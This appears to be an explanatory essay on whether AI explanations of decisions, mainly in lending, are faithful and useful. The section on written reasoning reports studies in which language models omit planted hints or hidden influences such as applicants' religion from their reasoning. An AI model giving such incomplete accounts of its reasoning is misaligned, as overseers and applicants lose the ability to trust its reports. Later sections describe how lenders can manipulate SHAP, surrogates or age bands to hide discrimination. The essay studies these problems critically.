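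Delaunay also ran a test in which the right explanation was known in advance. The model was instructed to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained any one of three code words, such as "velvet", and the note contained all three. KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP ranked the three code words highest in all 28 tests where the model followed the rule. LIME found only 57% of the code words and leave-one-out found 64%. Leave-one-out missed some because deleting one code word leaves two others that still trigger the rule.

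Like other attributions, even a perfect ranking doesn't show what would change the decision, because Shapley values give two code words equal shares whether the rule requires both words or either one is enough. Delaunay could usually tell the two kinds of rule apart by also calculating how pairs of words interact.

A deployer might also explain the wrong decision by accident. When Delaunay put two questions in one request, the yes/no answer changed for 11.7% of texts with the smallest model and 16.9% with the largest. The audit's attributions all came from questions asked separately, so they might not explain the answers a model gives in a hospital system that asks several at once.

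### The explanation a model writes about itself

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model that generates text is to ask for one. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the result isn't really an explanation. The model runs again to produce it, predicting suitable text word by word as it did for the answer. If the model can't access the parameters and internal values that produced the answer, the new text can't describe them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single request doesn't change this.

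Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and considers them "outputs like any other". Treating them as more than that can lead to serious mistakes, as when two New York lawyers filed a brief citing non-existent cases from ChatGPT after asking it whether the cases were real. Sarkar thinks these texts can still help people think critically about an answer, as long as the system warns users that the texts are not explanations.

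This is a strong argument against reading a self-explanation as a report of the model's internal computation. It is weaker against the more modest, testable claim that a self-explanation accurately describes how the model would treat other cases. That claim could be true even if the explanation contains no information about how the model reached this answer, because the same parameters produce the answer and the explanation.

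### Predicting the answers to altered cases

In the test, a reader sees one case and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answers to slightly altered cases. If the explanation is faithful, a reader who has it should predict more accurately than one who doesn't.

Suppose a language model made the invented lender's decisions. It would approve the refused applicant if the only change were that she had savings, or if the only change were that she didn't have the other loan, but it would refuse her if both changed. A reader without an explanation might predict refusal in all three cases and be right about one. A reader told that the model refused her "because of your other loan" would predict approval whenever the loan is gone, and would also be right about one. A reader told "because you have another loan and no savings to cover it" would expect either change to help, and would be right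 about two.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The first explanation has a gain of zero. The second has a gain of (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or 50%.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets were tables turned into short descriptions, about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the six table datasets, the altered cases were other records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoids the strange inputs that deleting words can create. Five language models acted as readers and made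 predictions for 7,000 pairs of cases.

Explanations helped the readers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

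To test whether a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

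About nine-tenths of the benefit of self-explanations could come from an explanation written by another capable model that sees the same case and answer. The remaining tenth is evidence that self-explanations also contain some special information. Models that reason in writing before they answer might get this advantage from rereading their reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had a small advantage.

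All the readers in the study were language models, so it does not show that a loan officer or an applicant would make better predictions. The 30% gain is also an average, so an applicant who receives one explanation can't tell from it whether hers is one of the misleading ones.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, although some providers withhold this text. This reasoning seems more trustworthy than an explanation requested afterwards, because it comes before the decision and can affect it. But it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

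To test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model then switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out, and acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. The paper itself checks the reasoning and the visible answer separately in 10,506 responses that followed a wrong hint, since a model may mention the hint in one but not the other.

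Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which they were substantially more faithful than similar non-reasoning models, though the comparison used only hints that tempt a model to agree with the user. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow planted hints less often, which makes these tests less useful.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about lending. The researchers tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on loan approvals, hiring and university admissions. A language model read a few of the applications and suggested factors that might matter. The researchers then varied each factor between two versions of the same application and compared the decisions. They counted a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and the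 tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants with identical financial details. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of the applications would find the model's explanation reasonable.

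In hiring, several models favoured women or applicants whose names suggested they were Black, by roughly 3 to 5 points, and seldom cited gender or race. When a factor was a hidden influence in one model but not in another, this was usually because the other model cited it.

These results show that religion influenced the loan decisions overall, but they don't prove that it caused any particular refusal, since some decisions may have changed by chance or because of the new wording. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift, and leave open whether a given shift is unfair.

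The gains that Mayne and colleagues found do not rule out hidden influences. If religion changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it can still help a reader predict most of the others. An auditor worried about a particular factor should therefore change it and run the model again, even if the model's explanations are useful on average.

### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

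A language model can also write its own counterfactual, an edited version of the input that is meant to change its answer. When given the edited text, the model often doesn't produce the intended answer. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), a model rewrote a maths problem to make the answer 25, but got 26 when it solved the new problem.

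A counterfactual that changes the model's answer may still be uninformative. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models usually changed far more of the input than they needed to. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models typically made edits too small to change the answer. A lender relying on such edits would tell a loan applicant either to change her finances far more than necessary or to make a change that wouldn't get her the loan.

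In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own answers would change. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and more plausible, in that they more closely matched the evidence people had marked. But the edits were also less faithful, because they changed the answer less often.

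A provider can avoid the failures by testing each counterfactual before showing it and searching for a smaller edit that still works. The test has to use a fresh request, because Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that the model's answer to the edited text depended heavily on whether the earlier conversation was still in its context. A counterfactual that passes is true whether or not the model can predict its own behavior.

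### Language models built to be readable

Madsen and colleagues, who built the readable language model Steerling-8B, trace many of these problems to ordinary training, which rewards good predictions but does nothing to make later explanations valid. They require a faithful attribution to have both *agreement* and *validity*. Agreement means that its numbers predict what happens when someone removes a word or changes an internal value. Validity means that training prepared the model for that kind of change. Masking words in an ordinary language model fails the validity requirement, which may be why it lowered the comprehensiveness scores for e-SNLI in Delaunay's audit. Written reasoning fails the agreement requirement because nothing in training ties it to the model's computation.

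Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on texts with masked words, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data. The model also has a layer of concepts with human-readable descriptions. The contributions of these concepts, plus an unexplained remainder, add up exactly to the score for each word the model might write. Guide Labs trained models with and without this layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale, while the company's measures of interpretability improved.

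As in any additive model, there is no dispute about how to divide the score, but the descriptions of the parts can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If an employer used such a model to choose whom to interview, the explanation could add up exactly and still attribute an effect to an applicant's interest in sports when it was partly due to gender.

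## Whether the recipient can detect a misleading explanation

An employer whose model attributes part of the effect of gender to "an interest in sports" may have made an honest mistake, or may have noticed the mistake and kept the label because it looks harmless. A rejected applicant would receive the same explanation in both cases, so could not tell from it which had happened.

### Shared and opposed interests

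Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a *cooperative* setting, the people who provide an explanation and those who receive it have the same aim, as when engineers look for a bug in their own model or a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an *adversarial* setting, their interests conflict. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory, so it has a reason to give her one that she can't contest.

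In a cooperative setting, misleading explanations are accidental, and everyone wants to discover them. Engineers can run several methods, investigate disagreements and discard what proves useless. The data can still mislead everyone involved. Bordt and colleagues describe a diagnostic model trained on features such as age and blood pressure but not on smoking. If smoking causes the disease, an explanation may highlight age instead, because it can only include features given to the model.

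A relationship can also change from one kind to the other. A hospital and a patient both want a correct diagnosis, but their interests diverge if the diagnosis is wrong and the patient sues. Bordt and colleagues treat providers and deployers as one party because their interests typically align, but a lender that buys scores from a credit agency might want to see the weights the agency keeps secret.

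### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of single decisions don't work in adversarial settings. They say people want explanations so that they can decide whether to trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. But a lender has little incentive to be truthful with an applicant it may never deal with again. Colleagues stop trusting someone who repeatedly gives them false explanations, but most applicants get only one.

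A lender deals with its supervisor for years and may fear bad publicity. This gives it a reason to explain its decisions honestly, but only if somebody can find out that an explanation is false.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect a misleading explanation, because they think a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. An attribution method summarises one of the model's many properties, and no objective standard makes that property the right one to report. A witness in court, by contrast, is expected to report what happened, and other evidence may show that she lied.

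This premise is too strong. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution has an exact value once someone specifies the baseline and how to treat missing features. A regulator could fix the method and these details in advance, and then an attribution would be either right or wrong. The premise is also weaker for counterfactuals, because "You would have been approved with savings" is true or false whatever method the lender used to find it.

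But even with a fixed method, the lender would choose the model, and models that are about equally good can have very different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even where their predictions matched. On breast cancer data, the two had similar error rates, but the linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while the random forest had none.

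The lender can also choose among true counterfactuals. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person. In a cooperative setting this is useful, since people can pick whichever suits them, but a lender that wants to avoid a discrimination claim can pick one that doesn't mention age. The counterfactuals also depended on the model. When two models made the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other.

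A lender could make all these choices without breaking any accepted rule of data science. It could say that it used a random forest because random forests are accurate, and SHAP because it is widely used. An applicant who suspected that the lender chose them to get a convenient explanation would have no evidence of it. The examples show that a lender can sometimes find a convenient alternative explanation without fabricating one, but they come from small public datasets and a few individual cases, so they don't show how often this would happen.

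### Models built to look innocent

A provider could also deliberately mislead recipients by manipulating LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods depend partly on the model's scores for unrealistic cases, which the provider can change without changing any real decision.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier, constructed by Slack and colleagues in 2020, that could be unfair to the people in the data while appearing fair on other inputs. Popoola and Sheppard cite the result as evidence that a provider can use LIME and SHAP to hide discrimination. In 2021 Slack and colleagues reported a related weakness in counterfactual explanations. A model could give members of one group advice that was much easier to follow than everyone else's once those members' details changed slightly.

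Another approach changes the baseline, the set of cases used for comparison, and leaves the model unchanged. Hwang and colleagues describe Fool SHAP, which selects these cases so that a protected feature, such as race or sex, gets a smaller share of the attribution. The selected cases still look much like the original data. A regulator could forbid such selection, so they asked how far a provider could reduce that share through ordinary data preparation alone.

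In one example, a lender wrongly refuses a loan to Ann, who is 30. SHAP attributes a large share of the decision to her age, which worries the lender because age is a protected feature. The lender then groups ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" and runs SHAP again. Thirty is unusually young among its applicants, but "under 50" is typical, so the share attributed to age falls.

For example, suppose that Ann and three other applicants are 30, 40, 50 and 40 years old, and that the model adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age. The average age is 40, so Ann's age gets a share of 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.10. If the lender replaces each age by the median of its group, the ages become 40, 40, 50 and 40. The average is then 42.5, and Ann's share is 0.01 × (40 − 42.5) = −0.025. The apparent effect of her age has fallen by three-quarters, although the model still adds 0.01 for each year. The explanation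 now describes a 40-year-old instead of Ann, but it still matches the decision if the model would also refuse a 40-year-old.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on American census survey data from Virginia. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 in one dataset of 46,144 people, and who had public health insurance in another of 25,524. For one person in the income data, dividing ages into 12 equal bands reduced the size of age's share from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth. Where age had been the most important feature, it frequently fell by three to five places. Combining white and Asian people, or white and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

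They also designed age bands to hide the importance of age. These generally hid it better than equal bands did, with little effect on the model's predictions. The 2026 comparison of grouped and continuous features found a milder effect on rankings. Ordinary grouping may therefore distort rankings less than grouping designed to hide a feature's importance. An outsider would struggle to tell the two apart, because analysts often group ages for good reasons.

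### A surrogate chosen to look fair

A lender can also choose a surrogate model that makes its decisions look better than they are. Aïvodji and colleagues studied this in 2019 as *fairwashing*, which Popoola and Sheppard describe as building a surrogate that appears fair to an auditor who relies on explanations.

The invented lender could do this with two rules from the earlier discussion of distillation. The strict rule approves only people with neither savings nor another loan, and the lenient rule refuses only people with another loan and no savings. Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 applicants are over 60 and that 80 of those 200 have savings. Half of the 80 have another loan, as do half of the 120 without savings. The approval rates are then as follows.

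| | Approved, over 60 | Approved, younger | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's actual decisions | 50% | 69% | – |
| Strict rule | 30% | 67.5% | 95% |
| Lenient rule | 70% | 70% | 95% |

The lender approves older applicants much less often than younger ones. If it publishes the lenient rule as an explanation of its model, the explanation won't show this gap. Nobody could object that the other rule is more accurate, because both match 95% of the decisions.

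Calculating fidelity separately for each age group would give a warning, because the lenient rule matches 98.75% of the decisions about younger people but only 80% of those about older people. But the same is true of the strict rule, which makes the lender look worse than it is. Unequal fidelity therefore shows that a surrogate is unreliable for one group, but not whether someone chose it to deceive. A supervisor who has the decisions needed to calculate fidelity could also find the gap without a surrogate, by comparing the two groups' approval rates.

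### What outsiders can check

An applicant on her own can check very little. She may notice that the explanation relies on false information about her, but she has no other decisions to compare it with.

Applicants are more likely to detect a misleading explanation if they pool their decisions and explanations, especially if the lender has made a broad claim. Suppose a lender says it refuses everyone who has another loan, but one applicant in 20 has another loan and was approved. A random group of 60 applicants would have about a 95% chance of including someone who can disprove the claim.

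Claims about a narrow range of cases are much harder to check. Suppose a lender uses 20 yes/no features, and its explanation of a refusal applies only to applications that differ from the refused one in at most one feature. The explanation then covers 21 of the 1,048,576 possible applications. If applicants were spread evenly across these, a pool of 50,000 people would contain about one whose case could test the explanation. Real applicants resemble one another more than that, but real models also have features with many more than two values. In 2024 Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg concluded that auditing such local explanations is hard.

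An examiner can detect misleading explanations much more easily if she can submit any application and see both the decision and the explanation. She can test whether explanations match the model's behaviour and whether similar cases get similar explanations. But Bordt and colleagues argue that she no longer needs the explanations, because she can run the model on cases she chooses and measure, for example, whether it approves men and women equally often. They advise her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions, since the lender has no reason to produce explanations that reveal discrimination.

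One argument against post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings is that a recipient without access to the model can't check the explanation, while an examiner with access can learn more from the model itself.

The advice to test the model directly is sound when a lender offers an explanation as proof of its innocence, but less convincing when the explanation counts against the lender. If a correctly calculated interventional SHAP value shows that the model uses a forbidden feature, an examiner has good evidence, and the lender's interest in hiding it doesn't weaken it. Explanations can also help an examiner with little time decide which of hundreds of features to test. The applicant usually has no access to the model, so the advice doesn't help her unless somebody tests the model on her behalf.

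Testing decisions alone can also miss a kind of unfairness that Popoola and Sheppard describe. For example, a lender might approve two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group, even though its model penalises one of them more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model is free of such bias. An examiner who can query the model could still look for it by raising both applicants' debts step by step and recording when each one is refused.

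Whatever she tests, her cases need to resemble real applicants. A model like the one Slack and colleagues built would also behave well on unrealistic test cases, so her results could be misleading in the same way as SHAP's. She also needs to know that she is testing the model the lender uses on its customers.

An examiner who could also read the source code and the training data could rule out deliberate tampering with the explanation program, retrain the model with other settings and see how much the explanations change. But Bordt and colleagues point out that she would still have no grounds for calling one reasonable choice of settings wrong. Even a cryptographic proof that the lender calculated an explanation as stated would leave the lender free to choose among reasonable settings. Bordt and colleagues also say more research is needed on which legally relevant properties an examiner can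 establish by querying a model.

They conclude that if society isn't willing to give lenders this much discretion, the only solution is to forbid black-box models in favour of readable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The invented lender gives some reason for caution, because its four-row table is completely readable, but a lender could still have chosen that table over an equally accurate one to suit its own purposes.

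### Do honest explanations help people catch errors?

Even if the lender is not trying to deceive anyone and its explanation is accurate, the reader still has to notice when the decision itself is wrong.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested this with 8,860 British adults. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw five invented credit applications and earned money for correctly deciding whether to accept or challenge each outcome. A simple decision tree built on real credit files made the credit decisions, and a decision counted as wrong if it didn't match the researchers' own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment.

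The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- a *data overview*, which listed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants
- a *feature explanation*, which listed only the features the algorithm considered, how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt
- a *combination* of the two, limited to the features the algorithm considered
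- the *combination with the rule*, which added the exact rule behind the decision.

Three of the five decisions were wrong, and all three were refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The table shows how many people judged each decision correctly with the data overview, and the difference in percentage points for the other explanations.

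| Decision | Data overview | Feature explanation | Combination | Combination with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

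People who were told how the algorithm used its features were slightly better at noticing false data but worse at noticing the algorithm's bad reasoning. Adding the exact rule made them even worse at this, and only about three in ten then challenged the refusal made without considering an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More information may make an error harder to find, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found in 2021. Or readers who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it is a good rule. The second reason fits the results well, because showing the rule did the most harm when the rule was bad and the algorithm had followed it correctly.

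Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. The data overview listed information that the algorithm had ignored, which drew attention to the fact readers needed to challenge the last refusal. The other explanations were faithful to the algorithm, but they left out whatever it hadn't considered, so they gave readers less help in seeing what was missing. A lender could fix this by adding a list of relevant information that the algorithm did not use.

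The participants didn't notice that they were doing worse. With the data overview, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision and 62% thought they had enough information. The other explanations raised these shares by 4 to 6 points and 12 to 16 points respectively. The share who could name the algorithm's most important feature also rose by 16 to 18 points, but knowing this didn't help them see that the algorithm relied on the feature too much.

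The experiment had only one example of each kind of error, so the size of these effects may depend on details of the examples. It also had no group without an explanation, so it can show that some explanations work better than others, but not whether any is better than none. And the participants judged invented applications, while a real applicant knows her own finances and has more at stake.

### Following a model into its mistakes

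Unlike an applicant, a loan officer or a doctor uses the model's output to make a decision of their own. If an explanation makes them more willing to follow the model in general, they will also follow it more often when it is wrong.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 80 people each made predictions about eight cases with a model's help. Their predictions were correct about two-thirds of the time. People in a condition labelled "Everything" agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also trusted the model more than the baseline group did, with an average rating of 25.3 against 16.8.

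With so few people and only eight cases each, the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on human review to catch a model's errors, because a reviewer who accepts nine out of ten errors provides very little protection. The additional trust was also unrelated to whether the model was trustworthy.

### Noticing discrimination

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected feature directly with models that used a *proxy*, a feature correlated with it. Explanations helped people detect the direct bias but not the proxy bias. With both kinds of model, people who saw explanations were more likely to agree with the biased predictions.

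Anyone can see the problem if an explanation lists sex as a reason for a refusal, but if it lists the applicant's neighbourhood, the reader has to know who lives there. Many lenders leave protected features out of their models, so the discrimination that remains is likely to be the kind that explanations didn't help people detect. A lender could tell readers which features are closely correlated with protected ones, but it would have to look for those correlations first.

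Results for images are no better. *Do explanations expose bias?* (2025) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image, help people choose between a fair face-recognition model and a biased one. Participants chose no better than chance or favoured the biased model. This may reflect a limit of saliency maps more than of explanations in general, because a highlighted cheek or forehead doesn't show how the model treats other faces.

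The style of explanation also affects which problems people notice. *Explaining Models* (2019) tested four styles with more than 160 online workers. Some styles made the model seem less fair, while others increased people's confidence that it was fair. Different styles also appeared to be better at exposing different problems, such as bias throughout the model or unequal treatment in a particular case. A lender could therefore choose a style that makes its model look fair, and an examiner could ask for more than one style.

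Even a well-meaning lender could easily choose the wrong explanation if it relied on a customer survey. The "Everything" group made the most errors by following the model and was also significantly more satisfied with the explanation. Belton and colleagues recommend testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation, instead of relying on their opinion of it. A lender could do this by showing people both correct and incorrect decisions and counting how many of the incorrect ones they challenge.

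## How much of a proprietary model an explanation reveals

A provider that explains its model well may worry that a competitor will collect the explanations and rebuild the model from them. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell OQ which elements went into her score and how much weight each had. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from the answers it gives. How much an explanation adds to this risk depends on what it contains and on what the copier could have learned without it.

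### One operation with two uses

Distillation trains a second model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers as the first. Someone who wants to copy a model does the same thing, and success in both cases is measured by fidelity, or how closely the second model's answers match the first's. A perfect surrogate is therefore also a perfect copy, and a provider that publishes one reveals how its model decides every case. A surrogate meant as an explanation has to be simple enough to read, but a copy does not.

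A copy of a model may be easier to read than the original. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) rebuilt random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They note that large forests may contain redundant parts, so a single, more compact tree can sometimes give the same answer for every input.

Explanations of single decisions create a milder version of the same conflict. Günther and colleagues define an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be, which is also what someone trying to copy the model wants. But an applicant needs to know only about applications close to her own, while a copier needs to know about all kinds. A lender that wants to explain its decisions and keep its model secret has to rely on this difference.

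*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes two aims a copier may have, accuracy and fidelity. A rival lender wants accuracy, because it needs to predict repayment and has no reason to reproduce the original's mistakes. Someone trying to fool the original wants to know its mistakes too, so they need a copy with high fidelity.

### What one refusal letter gives away

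The invented lender's two yes/no features allow four kinds of application, so there are 16 possible rules for approving or refusing them. Each statement in a letter to the refused applicant would halve the number of rules she has to consider.

| What the lender tells her | Decisions she knows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 16 |
| "We refused your application" | 1 | 8 |
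| "We would have approved it if you had savings" | 2 | 4 |
| "We would also have approved it if you had no other loan" | 3 | 2 |
| "But we would refuse you if you made both changes" | 4 | 1 |

The warning in the last row could save her from a second refusal, but it also reveals the last of the four decisions. Without explanations, a copier would have to submit four applications, one of each kind, instead of one to learn as much.

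A letter like this one would reveal a much smaller share of most real models' decisions. With 20 yes/no features, there are over a million kinds of application, and the letter would disclose the decisions on four of them.

General guarantees can disclose more than they seem to. Suppose a different lender promises that having savings never lowers a score and having another loan never raises one. If the lender tells a refused applicant that savings would get her approved despite her other loan, she can infer that it also approves people with savings and no other loan. The two counterfactuals would then disclose all four decisions even without a warning. Because the promise lets applicants infer decisions they weren't told about, it makes the advice safer to follow but also makes the model easier to copy.

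The letter does not disclose the scores, but SHAP values could help someone work them out. The refused applicant knows her own score of 0.4, and her SHAP values against all 1,000 applicants are 0 for savings and −0.305 for the other loan. If she also knows how many applicants are in each group, the interventional formula gives her two equations for the three scores she doesn't know. She could then calculate all three if someone in any other group told her their score. Without SHAP values, two applicants who compared scores would know only their own two.

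### The copier without explanations

Because answers alone can be enough to copy a model, a copier's success doesn't show how much an explanation helped. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. They argue that the right comparison is with the same copier without the explanations:

contribution of explanations = success with answers and explanations − success with answers alone

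To measure how much explanations help someone copy a model, the copier's background knowledge and number of queries have to be the same with and without explanations. Many studies also change the copying method, so part of the improvement they report may come from a better method. Counting queries can also mislead, because a service may run the model many times to produce one SHAP explanation, and a single explanation of an image may contain a number for every pixel.

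In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues single out as a relatively clean comparison, Yan and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match either the originals' predictions alone or both their predictions and their explanations. Using the explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 1.53 on pictures of clothing, but by up to 9.25 and 7.45 on two harder sets of images.

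### Gradients

The gradient of a linear model consists of the model's weights. If the lender used the formula 0.6 + 0.2S − 0.3L and treated savings and loans as quantities, the gradient for any applicant would be 0.2 and −0.3. One explanation would therefore disclose both weights, and anyone who had it could then find the constant, 0.6, from one score.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this beyond linear models. It proves that the number of gradients needed to copy a neural network with one hidden layer exactly depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of features. The proof requires the units' weights to be linearly independent, meaning no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

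They also tested image classifiers, using a hypothetical service that returns a gradient with each answer. A copy of a small network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For colour photographs, copying the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18.

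In these main experiments, the copier had images like those in the training data and used the same type of network as the original. With random noise instead of images of digits, 10 gradient queries still produced a copy that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one that was 71% accurate. Gradients also helped in most tests where the copier used a different type of network, though they helped very little when it used ResNet-18 to imitate VGG11.

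These results don't apply to a bank's credit model if it is made of decision trees, because a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based explanation of such a model would reveal almost nothing, either to someone trying to copy the model or to an applicant trying to understand a decision.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives someone copying a model a second case with a known decision, often close to the point where the decision changes. Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to study copying with counterfactuals. They assumed that the copier understands the prediction task as well as the model's designer does, and varied what the copier knows about the training data and model type.

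One of Oksuz and colleagues' tasks was to predict from the Adult census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They report that copies reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, even when the copier knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since even a rule that approves everyone matches 65% of the invented lender's decisions. A more informative result is that a copier with counterfactuals but no knowledge of the data's distribution could outperform one who knew the distribution and had eight times as many answers but no counterfactuals.

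Giving several varied counterfactuals for each case helped the copier further. This is awkward for lenders, because variety also lets an applicant choose advice she can follow.

How closely a model can be copied also depends on the type of counterfactual. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) compares six types on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. With 100 or 200 queries, copies matched the original on 91% to 96% of test cases for five of the types, including ROAR, the method designed to give advice that survives changes to the model. For the sixth, C-CHVAE, they matched on only 77% to 82%. All but one of the six types often recommended going well past the point where the decision changes. Applicants who followed that advice would have done more than necessary, and except with C-CHVAE, their extra effort would have done little to keep the lender's model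 secret.

Under ideal conditions, counterfactuals can reveal a model completely. Khouna and colleagues prove that their method rebuilds any decision tree or random forest with 100% fidelity if a service returns the closest possible counterfactual within whatever range of cases the copier specifies. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of thresholds for each feature. That product is 1,000 for three features with ten thresholds each and 10 billion for ten such features. In their experiments on decision trees, however, the method needed far fewer queries than the earlier exact method they compared it with.

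Few real services would answer such requests. An applicant can ask what would have got her the loan, but a lender has no reason to let her ask for the closest approved case among, say, people aged 30 to 35 with incomes between $40,000 and $42,000. A lender also can't protect itself just by using a less exact search for counterfactuals. Some copiers train a model on counterfactuals instead of reconstructing the original exactly. Khouna and colleagues found that these copiers did better with counterfactuals from an ordinary search program than with the closest possible ones. They suggest this was because the ordinary program's results were more varied.

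### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME explanations appear to help copiers much less, at least as copiers have mostly used them on tables of data. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AUTOLYCUS, a copying method that Oksuz and colleagues published in 2024. AUTOLYCUS uses the features that an explanation ranks highest to decide which cases to ask about next. It had produced good copies, but nobody had tested whether the explanations were the reason.

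Magara and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of features and left everything else the same. They tested six datasets and five types of model, including decision trees and logistic regression. Compared with the random choice, the SHAP ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points and the LIME ranking by −0.64, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. Individual results varied widely in both directions. On a mushroom dataset, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression.

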